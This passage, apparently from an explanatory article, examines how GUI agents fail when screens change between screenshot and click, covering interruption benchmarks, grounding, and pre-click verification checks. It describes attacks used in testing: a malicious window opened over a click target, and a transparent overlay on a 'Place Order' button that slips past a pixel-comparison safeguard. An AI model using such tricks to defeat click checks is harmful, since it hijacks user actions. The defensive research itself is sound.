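| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 32.9 |

These drops show how well agents deal with an interruption they can see, not how well they handle the timing problem. The program takes a new screenshot after the interruption appears and gives it to the agent before the agent acts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still completed 96% of the tasks it could do without interruptions when the dialog had a button for dismissing it, but 41% when the only option was a longer route, such as installing an update and then returning to the task.

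Some of the variation is also due to chance. The percentages imply that GPT-4o completed 22 tasks with interruptions that it had failed without them. The interruptions are unlikely to have helped, so the outcome of many tasks probably varies from one attempt to the next.

A separate test measured how much agents lose by having to find coordinates themselves. In the main experiment, the program looked up each element's position in the app's interface structure, a text description of everything on the screen. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to work from the screenshot alone, its success rate without interruptions fell from 80.26% to 45.33%, a drop of 35 percentage points (the paper calls it "almost 35%"). AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which had been trained on phone screens, gained only 3.3 points from being given the coordinates.

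Exact coordinates solve the grounding problem without solving the timing problem, because they go out of date as quickly as the screenshot does.

### What earlier screens can reveal

On the travel site, the pop-up looks ordinary in a single screenshot, and an agent can tell that it moves only by comparing that screenshot with earlier ones. An agent with that history could stop aiming at the Close button and look for another way past the pop-up. An agent that has seen a site load advertisements late could wait and take another screenshot before clicking. But having the history isn't enough, since the agent on the travel site remarked that the pop-up kept reappearing and still couldn't close it.

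Predicting where the pop-up will be next is harder. A 6.5-second gap plus a three-second pause puts the screenshots nearly ten seconds apart, and the pop-up could have changed direction several times in between. A history of only screenshots and actions also lacks timestamps, so the model can't calculate a speed.

Interaction history can't show a change that happens after the last screenshot, whether it holds five screenshots or 20. If processing the longer history slows the model down, the screen has more time to change before the click.

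History can also mislead an agent after an interruption. In one D-GARA run, GPT-4o had typed a search term when the app crashed. It reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without typing the term again. Its history showed that it had already entered the term, but the search box now contained the app's own suggestion.

### Checking again just before the click

Jiang and colleagues tested ten browser agents on 14 pages that changed while the agent was deciding. The seven agents that clicked on coordinates hit the wrong thing in each of the five cases where the layout changed. The other three told the browser which element to click, wherever it was, and avoided the error every time. But all ten failed when the button stayed in place and something else changed, such as a price rising above the user's limit.

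The researchers then tried two remedies on one of the coordinate-based agents. A warning in the prompt about changing pages made no measurable difference. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong, so the warning may have made errors rarer without improving the score. The second remedy was a program that monitors the page while the model chooses an action and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. It prevented every error, added less than 0.05 seconds per step and reduced the unprotected gap to about 0.13 seconds. If the page changed once every two minutes, the shorter gap would lower the risk per click from about 5% to 0.1%.

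Xu developed a similar check for whole desktops. Just before the click, a program takes a fresh screenshot and compares it with the old one, both around the target and across the screen. It also checks for suspicious new windows. In tests, a malicious program opened a window one second after the agent's screenshot, in some cases directly over the target. The check blocked the click in all 180 trials and took less than 0.1 seconds. Having a model re-examine the screen would take about 5 seconds, and the screen could change again in that time.

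A check that compares pixels misses invisible changes. When Xu placed a transparent layer over a web page's "Place Order" button, the check stopped only one click in 45, and that was by accident. The check can also stop clicks unnecessarily. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but the check reacts when 0.2% of the screen changes, so a playing video could set it off. Jiang and colleagues likewise warn that harmless page updates, such as a refreshed advertisement, can cause pauses.

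Cancelling a click also leaves the task unfinished. On the travel site, the desktop check would probably block every attempt to close the pop-up, because the pop-up would have moved each time. If the agent has a separate grounding model, the planner could first decide to click Close, and the program could then take a fresh screenshot for the grounding model alone. GUI-Cursor takes 0.59 seconds for one guess, and in that time the drifting close button would move about 1 pixel instead of 13. Neither Xu nor Jiang and colleagues tested this arrangement. It also wouldn't help when the change affects the decision itself. If the price changed after the planner decided to buy, the grounding model would still accurately click "Buy" at the new price.
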